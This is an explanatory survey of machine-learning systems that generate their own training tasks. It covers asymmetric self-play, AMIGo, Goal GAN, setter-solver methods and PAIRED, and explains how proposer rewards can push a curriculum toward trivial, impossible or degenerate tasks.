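# Learners that generate their own training tasks and the incentive to propose easy problems

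## How a learner sets its own tasks, and why the easy ones can pay

Some machine-learning systems generate the tasks they train on. In such a system, a proposer constructs a task, a solver attempts it, and a training procedure adjusts both based on the result. The main aim is to improve the solver, and the proposer's role is to give it useful practice. Researchers call this arrangement asymmetric self-play because the two parts have different jobs, unlike the two copies of one program that play each other at Go. Depending on the paper, the proposer may also be called Alice, adversary, teacher, challenger, conjecturer or questioner, and the solver Bob, protagonist or student.

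The proposer also learns, and it learns to produce whatever tasks its reward favors. The reward therefore needs particular care in the design, because one that looks sensible can still fill the solver's training with tasks from which it learns nothing.

### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error. Its policy is a rule, now usually a neural network, that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. One complete attempt at a task is an episode, and the reward is a number that scores it. After an episode, policy-gradient methods adjust the network's parameters to make actions that led to more reward than expected more probable, and those that led to less reward less probable. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017) trained both agents this way in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, subtracting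 from each reward a baseline, which is a running prediction of that reward. The adjustment therefore depends on the difference between the actual and predicted reward, and is zero when the prediction was exactly right.

For a language model, an episode is a written answer, and each action is the choice of the next word or word fragment. The reward is often 1 if a verifier (a program such as a code executor or a proof checker) accepts the answer, and 0 otherwise. This training is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

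### One round of the loop

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a training round in a form that fits most recent systems. The proposer, a language model, writes a short Python program and an input for it. An executor runs the program and records the output as the correct answer. A data gate then decides whether the task may enter the training pool; the strict version admits a program only if it runs without error and gives the same output twice. The solver draws tasks from the pool, sees each program and its input, and makes sixteen attempts per task to predict the output. Both roles then receive their rewards, and the training algorithm updates them. The solver receives 1 for each correct prediction. The proposer receives 1 minus the solve rate, which is the share of successes in eight fresh attempts at its task.

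Pu and colleagues use one network with separate prompts for the proposer and solver, whereas *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) starts both from the same model and then trains them separately. Its tasks are theorems in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, so the proposer does not need to supply an answer because the Lean compiler checks the solver's proof. In every version, the solver changes slightly each round, so a task that was worth setting in an earlier round may not be worth setting now.

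### Why not use tasks that people wrote?

Developers mostly supply the training problems, but a problem stops being useful once the solver always gets it right. In a single run of *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and several university groups, the number of problems that the model got right on every attempt kept rising, so fewer and fewer problems in each batch had any effect. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) mentions "millions of pounds" spent on new datasets that are hard enough for the latest models. Programs that generate puzzles automatically partly solve the problem, but according to *MagicBeanStalk* (2026), people still have to engineer these programs by hand, and the puzzles often vary only the surface of one fixed pattern of reasoning. *Golden Goose* (2026) converts ordinary internet text into checkable tasks. A trained proposer goes further. In *Absolute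 Zero* (2025), a single model both sets and solves the tasks, so the proposer and its environment supply the data instead of human experts.

The second reason concerns very hard tasks. The solver never succeeds on them, and a reward of 0 every time gives no information about what to change. Zhu and Han (2026), in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, gave a small model 64 attempts at each of 2,000 competition problems, and it failed every attempt on 147 of them. After 1,200 steps of training on the full set, it still had no success on more than three quarters of the 147. Better algorithms may not help. In the graph-search experiments of *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), denser rewards, better credit assignment and diversity bonuses all failed when the starting model never solved the task, but adding easy instances consistently got learning started.

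Such a solver therefore lacks tasks of intermediate difficulty. Zhu and Han made some by revealing part of a stronger model's solution. When the small model saw a quarter of the solution, the share of the 147 problems it solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 2.2% to 34%. The hope is that a proposer can supply such tasks without a stronger model, but this is uncertain. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared twenty released models with the models they started from and found that problems the starting model had failed in all eight tries contributed at most 2.1 percentage points to the score on any test set. Most of the rest came from answering within the length limit and more reliably.

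### Three tasks and two bad rewards

Suppose the solver is a small language model that can add but is unreliable at counting primes. The proposer can ask it to add 2 and 3, to count the primes between 100 and 150, or to find two even whole numbers whose sum is odd, which is impossible. The solver attempts each task eight times, and s is its solve rate on that task.

| Task | s | Proposer earns s | Proposer earns 1 − s | Does the solver learn? |
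|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Count the primes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Possibly |
| Two evens with an odd sum | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |

If the proposer is rewarded for the solver's success, the addition task earns the most. A designer worried about impossible tasks would naturally choose this reward, and a system in which the proposer and solver share one score uses it by default. If the proposer is rewarded for the solver's failure, the task with two even numbers earns the most. The prime count, the only useful task here, comes second under both rewards. Any reward that only rises with s, or only falls with it, is highest at one end of the scale, so a proposer that maximises it will abandon tasks in the middle.

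What "no learning" means can be made exact with the scoring rule that many of these systems use, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The solver makes a group of attempts at one task. Each attempt then gets an advantage, which is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

On the prime count, four attempts earn 1 and four earn 0, so the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1, and training makes the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less. All eight attempts earn 1 on the addition and 0 on the even numbers, so on both tasks every attempt's difference from the average is zero. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator so that the advantage is 0 and not 0 divided by 0.) The policy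 gradient multiplies each attempt's contribution by its advantage, so the solver learns nothing from these two tasks, which are the ones the two simple rewards favour.

The training signal weakens gradually as the true probability of success p, which s only estimates, approaches 0 or 1. The chance that eight attempts all succeed or all fail is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, an expression that *Goldilocks RL* (2026) gives for groups of any size. This chance is under 1% at p = 0.5, 43% at p = 0.1, and 92% at p = 0.01. One solution is to keep sampling until both a success and a failure turn up. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that this takes an expected 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 attempts, which is three at p = 0.5, about ten at p = 0.1, and about a hundred at p = 0.01. *DAPO* instead draws extra problems and discards those with a solve rate of 0 or 1. Adding this step last to a series of other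 improvements raised the score on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest from 42 to 50, though a filter can only select from existing problems.

### How much a task can teach: p(1 − p)

The expression in that denominator turns up throughout the literature, and it is easy to derive. Let the reward r be 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Its mean is p. Because 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, the mean of r² is also p. The variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean:

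Var(r) = p − p² = p(1 − p)

The variance, p(1 − p), is 0 at p = 0 and p = 1, 0.09 at p = 0.1 or 0.9, and highest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25. When advantages are not divided by the standard deviation, the variance equals the average squared advantage, and so the average squared push on the learner. On the prime count, where half the attempts succeed, the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5, and their average square is 0.25. With one success in eight, the advantage is +0.875 once and −0.125 seven times, and the average square is about 0.11, which is ⅛ × ⅞.

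Other papers reach the same formula in different ways. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) call it learnability and interpret p as the chance that the solver has a success to learn from and 1 − p as its room to improve. *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023) uses simple learning problems that can be solved on paper to derive a strategy based on the probability of success. Under an assumption about correlations between terms of the gradient, Foster and colleagues prove that, for language models, the expected improvement from one small training step has an upper bound proportional to p(1 − p).

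An upper bound limits how much a task can teach, but the task may teach much less. The proof also depends on the scoring rule. Foster and colleagues point out that GRPO removes the dependence on p(1 − p) by dividing by the standard deviation. Every mixed group then has an average squared advantage of exactly 1, whether it holds one success or four, and p matters only because it affects the chance of getting a mixed group. The exact curve is also open to question. *LearnAlign* (2025) presents the quadratic as the only smooth, symmetric, single-peaked function that peaks at intermediate difficulty, vanishes for mastered tasks, and agrees with measures based on Fisher information. The conditions on shape alone do not single it out, since the square of p(1 − p) also meets them. Zhu and Han cite earlier work in which the hardest problems gave the largest gains, which would put the best solve rate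 below one half. It is safest to treat the formula as right at solve rates of 0 and 1 and only roughly right in between.

It also has to be applied one task at a time. *Goldilocks RL* warns that a predicted success rate of one half may come from a mixture of very easy and very hard questions that the predictor cannot tell apart. For example, the addition task and the task about two even numbers have an average solve rate of 0.5, but the learner learns nothing from either.

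The measure works well for choosing among existing problems. Foster and colleagues sampled four times as many questions as they needed, estimated p(1 − p) from eight attempts at each, and trained on the top quarter. On MATH, a set of competition problems, final accuracy under one common algorithm rose from 19.1% to 21.8%, and the model matched the old best in 2.5 times fewer steps. Each step took 280 seconds instead of 220, so matching it took about half the time. These results are good evidence for using p(1 − p) as a filter but much weaker evidence for using it as a proposer's reward, because a proposer is trained to write questions that score highly on it, and nobody had written these questions with that aim.

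### Four ways a curriculum goes wrong

The curriculum is the sequence of tasks that the solver trains on. It can fail by being *trivial*, meaning that the solver always succeeds. Whether a task is trivial depends on the solver, and the easy instances in the graph-search experiments were valuable because that model could not yet solve them every time.

A task can be *impossible*, like the request for two even numbers with an odd sum. Impossible tasks are common wherever a machine writes the problems. Bailey and colleagues drew 5,000 theorems that software had translated into Lean, removed those that another model judged unprovable because of a translation error, and kept 3,323. A solve rate of 0 doesn't show whether a task is impossible or just too hard for now. The difference matters, since Zhu and Han's 147 problems looked impossible until the hints were added.

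A *repetitive* curriculum is harder to spot. Every task may have a solve rate near one half when the proposer first sets it, and p(1 − p) scores each task separately, so it doesn't penalize a task for being a near-copy of earlier ones. When Bailey and colleagues stopped updating the proposer, the solver soon exhausted the proposer's fixed range of problems.

The last kind is *difficult without being useful*. Suppose a program prints "heads" or "tails" at random, and the solver has to predict the output. The solve rate is one half and the variance is at its maximum, but there is nothing to learn. A careful data gate would reject that program, but other useless difficult tasks pass any check of correctness. Bailey and colleagues report that over long runs, a proposer rewarded only according to the solve rate drifts toward artificially complicated theorems that are valid but don't help the solver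 with anything else. Any task that earns the proposer its reward without helping the solver at anything wanted is called a degenerate task.

Many rewards that stop the proposer from favoring easy tasks push it toward tasks that are too hard. The simplest approach is to reward the proposer when the solver fails. Rutherford and colleagues note that in research on simulated environments, this often leads to levels no one could complete. The reward of 1 − s that Pu and colleagues use also rises with the solver's failure rate, so it is highest for a task the solver never gets right. In theory, a reward of p(1 − p) discourages both extremes, but a proposer whose tasks are all trivial, or all impossible, earns 0 for every one of them. Because the proposer also learns from differences in reward, it then gets no indication of whether to make its tasks harder or easier.

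Designers have tried three main kinds of reward for the proposer and, more recently, a fourth. Sukhbaatar and colleagues rewarded the proposer, Alice, for how much longer the solver, Bob, took than she did. PAIRED, a 2020 method for designing training environments, rewards estimated regret, the gap between the best return achievable on a task and the solver's return. Language-model systems in the line of *Absolute Zero* mostly base the reward on the solve rate and exclude tasks at one or both extremes of that rate. The fourth approach rewards the proposer for the solver's measured improvement after training on the task.

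## Asymmetric self-play: paying the proposer for the solver's extra time

Sukhbaatar and colleagues measure the difficulty of a task by the time it takes. In their scheme, two controllers take turns steering one simulated body, such as a car or a swimming worm. Alice, the proposer, and Bob, the solver, have separate parameters, and Alice sets a task by carrying it out herself. A self-play episode runs as follows:

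1. Alice starts in a state s₀ and acts for as many steps as she chooses, up to a limit.
2. She ends her turn with a special STOP action, which hands control to Bob.
3. In the *repeat* version, the environment first resets to s₀, and Bob must reach the state in which Alice stopped. In the *reverse* version there is no reset, and Bob must undo what she did and return to s₀.
4. The episode ends when Bob succeeds or time runs out, and both receive their rewards.

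Suppose Alice walks to a light switch, turns the light off and stops. In the reverse version, Bob has to turn it back on. Between these episodes, Bob also practises the task the researchers want done, called the target task, without Alice and for a separate reward.

### What Alice and Bob earn

Let t_A be the number of steps Alice takes before stopping and t_B the number Bob takes to finish. The rewards are:

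R_B = −γ t_B

R_A = γ max(0, t_B − t_A)

The constant γ only scales these rewards to match those of the target task. Bob earns more by being quick. Alice earns something only if Bob is slower than she was. The two of them share a limit of t_max steps, so if Bob fails, the rule charges him with all the steps that were left: t_B = t_max − t_A. With t_max = 30, the payments in units of γ are:

| Alice's steps | Bob's result | t_B | Alice earns |
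|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Succeeds in 1 step | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | Succeeds in 9 steps | 9 | 4 |
| 5 | Fails | 25 | 20 |
| 12 | Fails | 18 | 6 |
| 15 | Fails | 15 | 0 |

When Bob fails a task, Alice's reward is t_max − 2t_A, so each extra step she takes lowers it by two units, and from 15 steps on she earns nothing. Her best choice is the shortest task that Bob cannot do. Wandering at random for 20 steps earns her nothing, and neither does the trivial task, which removes the incentive to propose easy problems.

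If Bob succeeds with probability p and, when he succeeds, is as quick as Alice, her average reward for a task of fewer than 15 steps is (1 − p)(30 − 2t_A). This is the simple reward for failure, 1 − p, multiplied by a bonus for shorter tasks. For any given length, Alice still earns most when Bob never succeeds. Sukhbaatar and colleagues expect the bonus to solve this problem, because the shortest task beyond Bob's ability should be only just beyond it, so he might complete it by luck and learn from the success. This works when length tracks difficulty, but a short movement that needs great precision can remain too hard for Bob for a long time.

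Alice also earns more if Bob stays slow, which conflicts with the purpose of training him.

### Why Alice has to do the task first

Alice cannot propose an impossible task, such as finding two even numbers with an odd sum, because she has just reached the state she sets as the target, so at least one route to it exists. Her own time also gives a standard for Bob's, an idea that PAIRED's regret develops further. Because Alice acts out the task, the designer needs neither a list of possible tasks nor a language for describing them to Bob.

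Asymmetric self-play requires an environment that can be reset or whose changes can be undone. The repeat version needs a reset because Alice's route is a solution only if Bob starts where she did. In the reverse version, Bob must be able to undo every change Alice makes. If she breaks a glass, he cannot restore it. Even a reversible change may be much easier in one direction. In Mountain Car, a standard test in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, rolling down is far easier than climbing up. Sukhbaatar and colleagues therefore used only the repeat version there.

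### The argument that Bob ends up fast everywhere

The same authors argue that, in simple environments, this game would teach Bob a "fast policy", which gets from any state to any other in the fewest possible steps. They assume a finite number of states and deterministic transitions that depend only on the current state and action. They also assume that each policy is a table with a separate entry for every pair of current state and target, that starting states cover the whole environment, and that the game is either the repeat version or the reverse version in a perfectly reversible world.

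Suppose training has reached an equilibrium, meaning that neither Alice nor Bob could earn more by changing policy alone. The argument then has two steps:

- Alice must be earning 0. If some task paid her more than that, Bob would be taking longer on it than she did. He could switch to the fastest route and improve his reward, so this would not be an equilibrium.
- Bob must be fast on every task. If he were slow on one that Alice sometimes set, he could improve. If he were slow on one that she never set, she could start setting it, take the fastest route herself, and earn more than 0. Neither is possible in equilibrium.

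The second step assumes that Alice can switch to a task she never sets. Policy-gradient training makes small changes to what she already does, so it may never bring her to such a task. In that case, as the paper acknowledges, Bob is certain to be fast only on the tasks Alice gives him. The paper offers no guarantee when neural networks replace tables. The reverse game can also fail in a world that is not fully reversible, because one task that is especially slow to undo may earn Alice so much reward that she sets nothing else. The argument also leaves out the effect of the time limit. If the fastest route takes at least half of t_max, Alice gets no reward for the task however badly Bob does, so she has no reason to set it.

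Several of these gaps arise because Alice's reward is an average over her tasks. She can maximise it by finding the hardest task for Bob and repeating it, since the formula does not reward variety. Sukhbaatar and colleagues saw a mild form of this with the swimming worm, where Alice came to prefer one direction, so Bob mostly learned to swim that way. They suggested training several Alices and penalising them for behaving alike.

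### The experiments

The simplest test was a hallway of 25 states in a row, where Bob had to get from one random state to another, so the self-play task was practically the same as the target task. As a control, the researchers replaced Alice with one who moved left or right at random, which separates the effect of Alice's reward from the effect of simply having more tasks. The random Alice gave Bob some useful practice at the beginning but then held him back, because she almost never travelled far enough to set a long trip. The trained Alice also started out moving at random, so her first trips were short, but she lengthened them as Bob improved. With her, Bob eventually did about as well as a learner with a tuned bonus for visiting rarely seen states.

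In the next environment, a grid maze, Bob had to turn on a light, use a key switch to open a door, and walk through to a flag. In the dark he could see only the light switch. During one training run, the number of objects Alice handled per episode rose from none to one, then two and finally three, and she took longer before stopping as it rose. The random Alice never handled more than one. With the trained Alice, Bob learned the target task much sooner than he did by practising only that task.

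The other three environments were harder:

| Environment | Target task | Result with self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Climb out of the valley, with a reward only at the top | About level with two leading exploration methods, VIME and SimHash; training on the target task alone failed |
| SwimmerGather | Steer a two-jointed worm to apples and away from bombs | Earned reward sooner than VIME and SimHash; final level similar to SimHash |
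| StarCraft | Mine minerals, build a barracks and train as many soldiers as possible in 200 steps | Learned much faster than without self-play and finished above a bonus for rarely visited states |

SwimmerGather is perhaps the most informative of these, because self-play included no apples or bombs. Bob had learned only to swim, which was enough to give him a head start.

All these comparisons count only episodes of the target task. Sukhbaatar and colleagues leave out self-play because it uses no external reward, but it still takes computing time. In one version of the SwimmerGather experiment, three quarters of the steps in each batch were self-play. The results therefore show that the method needs fewer rewarded episodes, but they don't establish that it needs less experience overall.

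The benefit also depends on what Alice happens to teach. In the maze's target task, the light always starts off and Bob must turn it on. The researchers varied how often it started off during self-play. When it usually started on, Alice learned to turn it off. Bob then practised turning it back on in the reverse version, which was the skill he needed, but practised turning it off in the repeat version. With the light initially off in 30% of self-play episodes, the reverse version worked well and the repeat version did poorly. Across settings from 10% to 90%, gains were large when self-play resembled the target task and faded as it favoured the opposite habit. Alice's reward formula was the same in every case and did not include the target task. Racanière, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Automated curricula through setter-solver interactions*, consider this a basic limitation. The target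 tasks have to be close to those produced by repeating or undoing, and the researchers think guaranteeing this is probably as hard as the original learning problem.

### Can Alice keep up?

An early objection was that Bob may improve too quickly for Alice to keep up. Held, Florensa and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, warned that the asymmetry between the two could bias exploration. Sukhbaatar and colleagues read that paper's analysis as suggesting that the scheme was inherently unstable. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), by an overlapping group, describes how the scheme could break down if Bob learns to return from many states much faster than Alice can learn to reach them. To find a state that still defeats him, she would then need a policy as complex as his, which she has trouble learning.

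Alice's reward gives her little help in finding harder tasks at that point. If Bob is at least as fast as she is on every task she tries, max(0, t_B − t_A) is 0 each time, even though there may be unsolved tasks she hasn't tried. A proposer that is rewarded with p(1 − p) and sets only trivial tasks has the same problem.

Along with this objection, *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* reports an experiment that applied asymmetric self-play to a maze in which a moving point must return to a goal. The agent learned faster than it did when trained from uniformly chosen starting states, but then stalled and still failed from more than 40% of the starting states.

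Sukhbaatar and colleagues replied that the analysis by Held's group relied on a sudden jump in Bob's policy relative to Alice's, which is unlikely in practice. Their grid maze results support this, since Alice went on to tasks with three objects. But they didn't explain the stalled maze run, and they accept that Alice and Bob can get stuck in poor solutions. Although the stalled run comes from a group testing a rival to its own method, the risk of Alice stalling seems real, while "inherently unstable" seems too strong. *It Takes Four to Tango* (2022) later made a similar criticism, that Alice's own ability to explore and learn limits the goals she can set.

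### Proposers that name a goal without reaching it

One way around this limit is to have the proposer just specify a goal. In a method called Goal GAN, Held and colleagues trained a proposer network to output target positions. The solver tries each position three times, and the position counts as suitable if it succeeds once or twice. A second network learns to tell suitable goals from others, and the proposer learns to produce goals that this network classifies as suitable.

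The proposer no longer has to be a capable explorer, but its goals may now be impossible. In one test, the maze measured 6 by 6 metres and the proposer could choose any point in a 10-by-10-metre square, so at least 64% of that square was out of reach. To avoid starting with hopeless goals, Held and colleagues first trained the proposer on places the untrained solver had already visited. The practice goals also included some old ones to prevent forgetting. About 20% of all practice goals were suitably difficult, and that share held steady as the solver improved. The solver learned much faster than with random goals.

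Campero, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with AMIGo*, also let the proposer name goals, but they kept the idea of paying for the solver's time. They objected that Alice and Bob both have to act in the environment, which is costly, and that Alice can propose only places she has already reached. In AMIGo, a proposer called the teacher picks a tile on a grid, and the solver, called the student, must change what is on it, for instance by moving there or picking up a key. Let t⁺ be the number of steps the student needs and t* a threshold. The teacher's reward is:

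r = +α if t⁺ ≥ t*

r = −β if t⁺ < t*

If the student never reaches the goal, the rule sets t⁺ to 0, so the teacher loses β for an impossible goal, just as it does for an easy one. With a threshold of 10, the teacher gains α for a goal that takes 15 steps and loses β for one that takes four steps or is never reached. Alice, by contrast, gets her highest rewards when Bob fails.

This moves the task with the highest teacher reward to the other end of the solve-rate scale. If the student reaches a goal slowly enough on a fraction q of its attempts, the teacher's average reward is qα − (1 − q)β, which is highest at q = 1. The teacher therefore does best with a goal that the student always reaches, but slowly. The student can still learn a quicker route to such a goal, because its reward shrinks with every step. Once the student needs fewer than t* steps, the teacher loses β and has to look for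 a harder goal.

The threshold, t*, also has to rise, or the teacher could keep proposing goals that take the student barely long enough to reach. Campero and colleagues add 1 to t* whenever the student reaches goals in more than t* steps ten times in a row. A fixed threshold also produced a curriculum in their first trials, but they had to tune it carefully for each environment. Steps are an imperfect measure of difficulty, since walking to the far corner of an empty room takes many steps and little skill. The teacher therefore also receives the environment's reward when the student solves the real task, and another term in its training encourages varied goals. Adding a bonus for novel goals did not improve results.

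In 114 experiments on six exploration tasks in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds whose layout changes every episode, AMIGo was the only method to earn any reward on some of the hardest tasks. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions* (2022) later used the same kind of reward for goals expressed in language and capped the threshold.

### Separate terms for possible, suitable and varied

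AMIGo's single number has to discourage both trivial and impossible goals. A year earlier, Racanière and colleagues had given each requirement its own term. Their proposer, the setter, takes random noise and a requested success probability f, and turns them into a goal. A third network, the judge, learns from the solver's results to predict its chance of reaching any goal. The setter then learns by reducing the sum of three losses:

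- *Validity* is about whether any policy could reach the goal. The loss makes the setter more likely to produce goals that the solver has reached at some time, including those it reached while trying for something else.
- *Feasibility* is about what the solver can do now. The loss is (J(g) − σ⁻¹(f))², where J(g) is the judge's prediction in log-odds and σ⁻¹(f) is the requested probability in the same units. If the setter receives f = 0.9 and produces a goal that the judge puts at 0.5, the loss is (0 − 2.2)², or about 4.8.
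- *Coverage* is about variety. The loss is the average log-probability of the setter's own goals, so reducing it spreads the goals more widely.

Training draws f uniformly between 0 and 1, so the solver gets a mix of easy and hard goals, not only those it has a 50% chance of reaching. Alice receives only a score after the event, whereas the setter receives gradients through the judge that show how to change a goal so that its predicted success rate moves toward f. Even if the solver fails at every goal, these gradients can steer the setter toward easier ones, provided the judge has learned which goals those are.

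None of the three terms measures whether a goal is worth learning. Racanière and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that learns to do flips, which would be difficult and new but not particularly beneficial. When the designer has examples of the desired tasks, a fourth loss pulls the setter's goals toward them. The researchers found that this loss is usually not enough by itself, since the desired tasks may be too hard for the solver at first.

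They tested the system in a grid world and in a 3D room where the solver had to bring a given colour to the centre of its view. To see green, it sometimes had to carry a yellow object to a blue one and look at the boundary between them. The full method substantially outperformed earlier approaches and versions of itself with parts removed. It requires a judge that predicts well and a space of goals that the setter can model, which they warn is hard when an observer can't easily see which goals are possible in a given episode.

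### Learning from Alice's demonstration when Bob fails

At OpenAI, Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation*, went back to an Alice who acts. She controls a simulated robot arm and rearranges objects on a table, and Bob must produce the same arrangement from the same start. Her turn always lasts the same number of steps, so t_A can no longer show how hard the task is, and the researchers replaced the reward for extra time with fixed amounts:

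| Event | Alice's reward |
|---|---|
| Bob fails | +5 |
| Bob succeeds | 0 |
| The goal is valid: something has moved and nothing has fallen off the table | +1 |
| An object ends up outside the permitted area | −3 |

An invalid goal also ends the episode, which can otherwise continue for up to five goals. The reward for a valid goal encourages Alice to move objects early in training, before she can set difficult goals. The penalty and the validity rule keep her from winning by clearing the objects off the table.

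This is close to the plain reward for failure, without the discount for long tasks that restrained the original Alice. The OpenAI team made it workable by training Bob to imitate Alice's solution after he fails, in addition to his normal reinforcement learning. They call this *Alice Behavioral Cloning*. Alice has just produced the goal arrangement, so her recorded movements show Bob how to reach it, and he can learn something even from a task with a solve rate of 0.

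Alice may have reached the final arrangement by accident and by a clumsy route, so Bob copies her only on goals he failed. Early versions of the imitation sometimes changed Bob's policy so abruptly that training became unstable. The method therefore limits each update by giving no further benefit for raising the probability of one of Alice's actions beyond 1.2 times its previous value. In 20% of games, Alice or Bob plays against a past version of the other, to improve stability and prevent forgetting.

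Plappert and colleagues trained Bob on Alice's goals alone, whereas Sukhbaatar and colleagues had mixed self-play with practice on the target task. They then tested Bob on hand-designed tasks kept out of training, such as flipping a block, lifting it and stacking one on another. He could do many of them, including some with unfamiliar objects, whereas some comparison methods trained directly on a mixture of the block tasks failed completely. All the training and testing took place in simulation. Plappert and colleagues report that Bob's progress depended critically on the cloning, so the results are evidence for the method as a whole rather than for Alice's reward alone.

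Jansonnie, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Robotic Manipulation through Automatic Task Generation*, used the same combination to give a robot arm a set of reusable movements, and transferred some of the results to a real arm. Alice moved a 5-centimetre cube and paid a penalty for any goal outside a 35-centimetre workspace. They describe such penalties as a way for the designer to specify by hand what kinds of goals Alice should propose. Their training ends when Alice no longer proposes anything new and Bob can solve everything she sets. That could mean that Bob has mastered the workspace or that Alice has stalled, so Bob must also be tested outside her tasks. As training went on, random combinations of his movements carried the cube to more and more of the positions it could reach, which is evidence that he was mastering the workspace.

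## PAIRED: paying the proposer for regret

Alice sets her tasks in a world someone else built. She can move a block or turn off a light, but she can't add a wall to a maze or make a robot heavier. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) gave the proposer control of the world and rewarded it for the gap between two solvers' scores. They call the method PAIRED, for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design.

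### Environments with free parameters

In unsupervised environment design (UED), the developer supplies an environment with some features, called free parameters, left open. For a maze, the developer specifies how the solver moves and the reward for reaching the goal, but not the positions of the walls, the goal and the start. A complete setting of the free parameters, written θ, gives an ordinary environment, which most papers call a level. The parameters can also change over time. In a robot simulation, θ might be a series of pushes, one for each time step.

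UED is the problem of choosing θ automatically so that the solver keeps learning. A solution is an *environment policy*, a rule that takes the solver's current policy π and returns a probability for each possible θ. This spares the developer from predicting which settings will matter. For example, a developer training a warehouse robot to pick objects out of a bin can easily specify that the objects can lie anywhere, but would struggle to list all the ways they might pile up.

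Let U_θ(π) be the average return of policy π on level θ. Dennis and colleagues compare three environment policies and match each to a rule from decision theory:

| Environment policy | Levels it chooses | Matching decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | All settings, with equal probability | Insufficient reason: treat every possibility as equally likely and pick the best average |
| Minimax adversary | The level where U_θ(π) is lowest | Maximin: pick the policy with the best worst outcome |
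| Minimax regret | Mainly the level where π falls furthest short of the best possible return | Minimax regret: pick the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest |

The rules on the right are for "decisions under ignorance", in which someone must choose without knowing how likely each state of the world is. Dennis and colleagues trace the first rule to Laplace. Sinn (1980) credits the minimax criterion to Wald and minimax regret to Niehans and Savage. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) studied such criteria by the axioms they satisfy. A developer who doesn't know which levels the solver will face after training faces the same kind of choice.

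Choosing a way to generate levels amounts to choosing a decision rule, and this holds beyond these three rules. Dennis and colleagues prove that, in a finite environment, for any ranking of deterministic policies that meets two conditions, some environment policy reproduces it. The ranking must place a policy above any policy it totally dominates, meaning that its worst outcome on any level beats the other's best outcome on any level. It must also rank two policies equally if both are certain to get the same outcome.

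Two of the paper's examples show how the rules can disagree. In the first, policy A scores 0 on both of two levels, and policy B scores 100 on one and −1 on the other. Maximin picks A because its worst score is higher. But A falls 100 short of the best possible score on the level where B scores 100, while B never falls more than 1 short, so minimax regret picks B. In the second example, a cautious policy scores 75 on each of five levels. Each of five rivals scores 100 on four levels and 0 on the other, with each rival failing on a different level. The rivals average 80, so insufficient reason picks one of them. The cautious policy's largest regret is 25 and each rival's is 100, so minimax regret picks the cautious policy.

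### How a minimax adversary ends up with impossible levels

The minimax adversary is the simplest proposer that adapts to the solver. *COvolve* (2026), which applies UED to environments written by language models, gives its rule as:

Λ(π) = argmin_θ U_θ(π)

A minimax adversary's reward is the negative of the solver's return, which makes it a version of the reward for failure, 1 − s. In a maze, the adversary can keep the solver's return at 0 by walling off the goal, and it then has no reason to change the maze. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes impossible levels as the usual result of this objective.

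Alice couldn't set impossible tasks because she had to complete each one first. A proposer that places walls doesn't have to solve the level itself, so it can create impossible ones. POET, an earlier method that built terrain for a two-legged walker, tested every agent on many new environments and discarded the environments where rewards fell outside a range the designers had chosen by hand. Dennis and colleagues objected that this wasted a lot of computation, and they wanted the reward itself to exclude impossible levels.

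### The algorithm

PAIRED does this by adding a second solver. The *adversary* is the proposer, the *protagonist* is the solver that the developer wants to train, and the *antagonist* is another solver, allied with the adversary. One round goes as follows:

1. The adversary chooses θ, which fixes a level.
2. The protagonist and antagonist each play that level several times, separately.
3. The algorithm computes the regret from their returns.
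4. The adversary and the antagonist each receive the regret as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative. Reinforcement learning then updates all three.

The regret is:

REGRET = U_θ(antagonist) − U_θ(protagonist)

True regret compares the protagonist with the best possible policy for the level. That policy is generally unavailable, as Beukman and colleagues note, so PAIRED uses the antagonist in its place. If neither solver can complete a level, both score 0 and the adversary gets no reward. It gets a reward only when the antagonist scores higher than the protagonist.

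In practice, a single attempt by each solver gives a noisy comparison. Dennis and colleagues therefore take the antagonist's best run and the protagonist's average:

REGRET ≈ max(antagonist's returns) − mean(protagonist's returns)

If the antagonist scores 0, 0.7, 0.8 and 0 in four runs and the protagonist scores 0, 0, 0.6 and 0, the estimate is 0.8 − 0.15 = 0.65. Taking a maximum on one side and a mean on the other also has a side effect. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns 0, and both solvers succeed independently with the same probability p. The antagonist is no better than the protagonist, so the difference in their average returns is 0. With n antagonist runs, however, the expected estimate is:

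1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − p

For n = 2, this simplifies to p(1 − p), the measure of how much can be learned from a task. With four runs, the peak moves from p = 0.5 to about 0.37. The estimate can therefore reward the adversary for levels that the protagonist solves only sometimes, even when the antagonist is no better than the protagonist.

Dennis and colleagues also tried training the two solvers on the ordinary environment reward and using regret only to reward the adversary. The protagonist then learned to solve more complex mazes. They suggest that regret is a noisy reward for a solver because it depends partly on how well the other solver plays, which the first can't observe or control.

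### Four mazes and a bonus for speed

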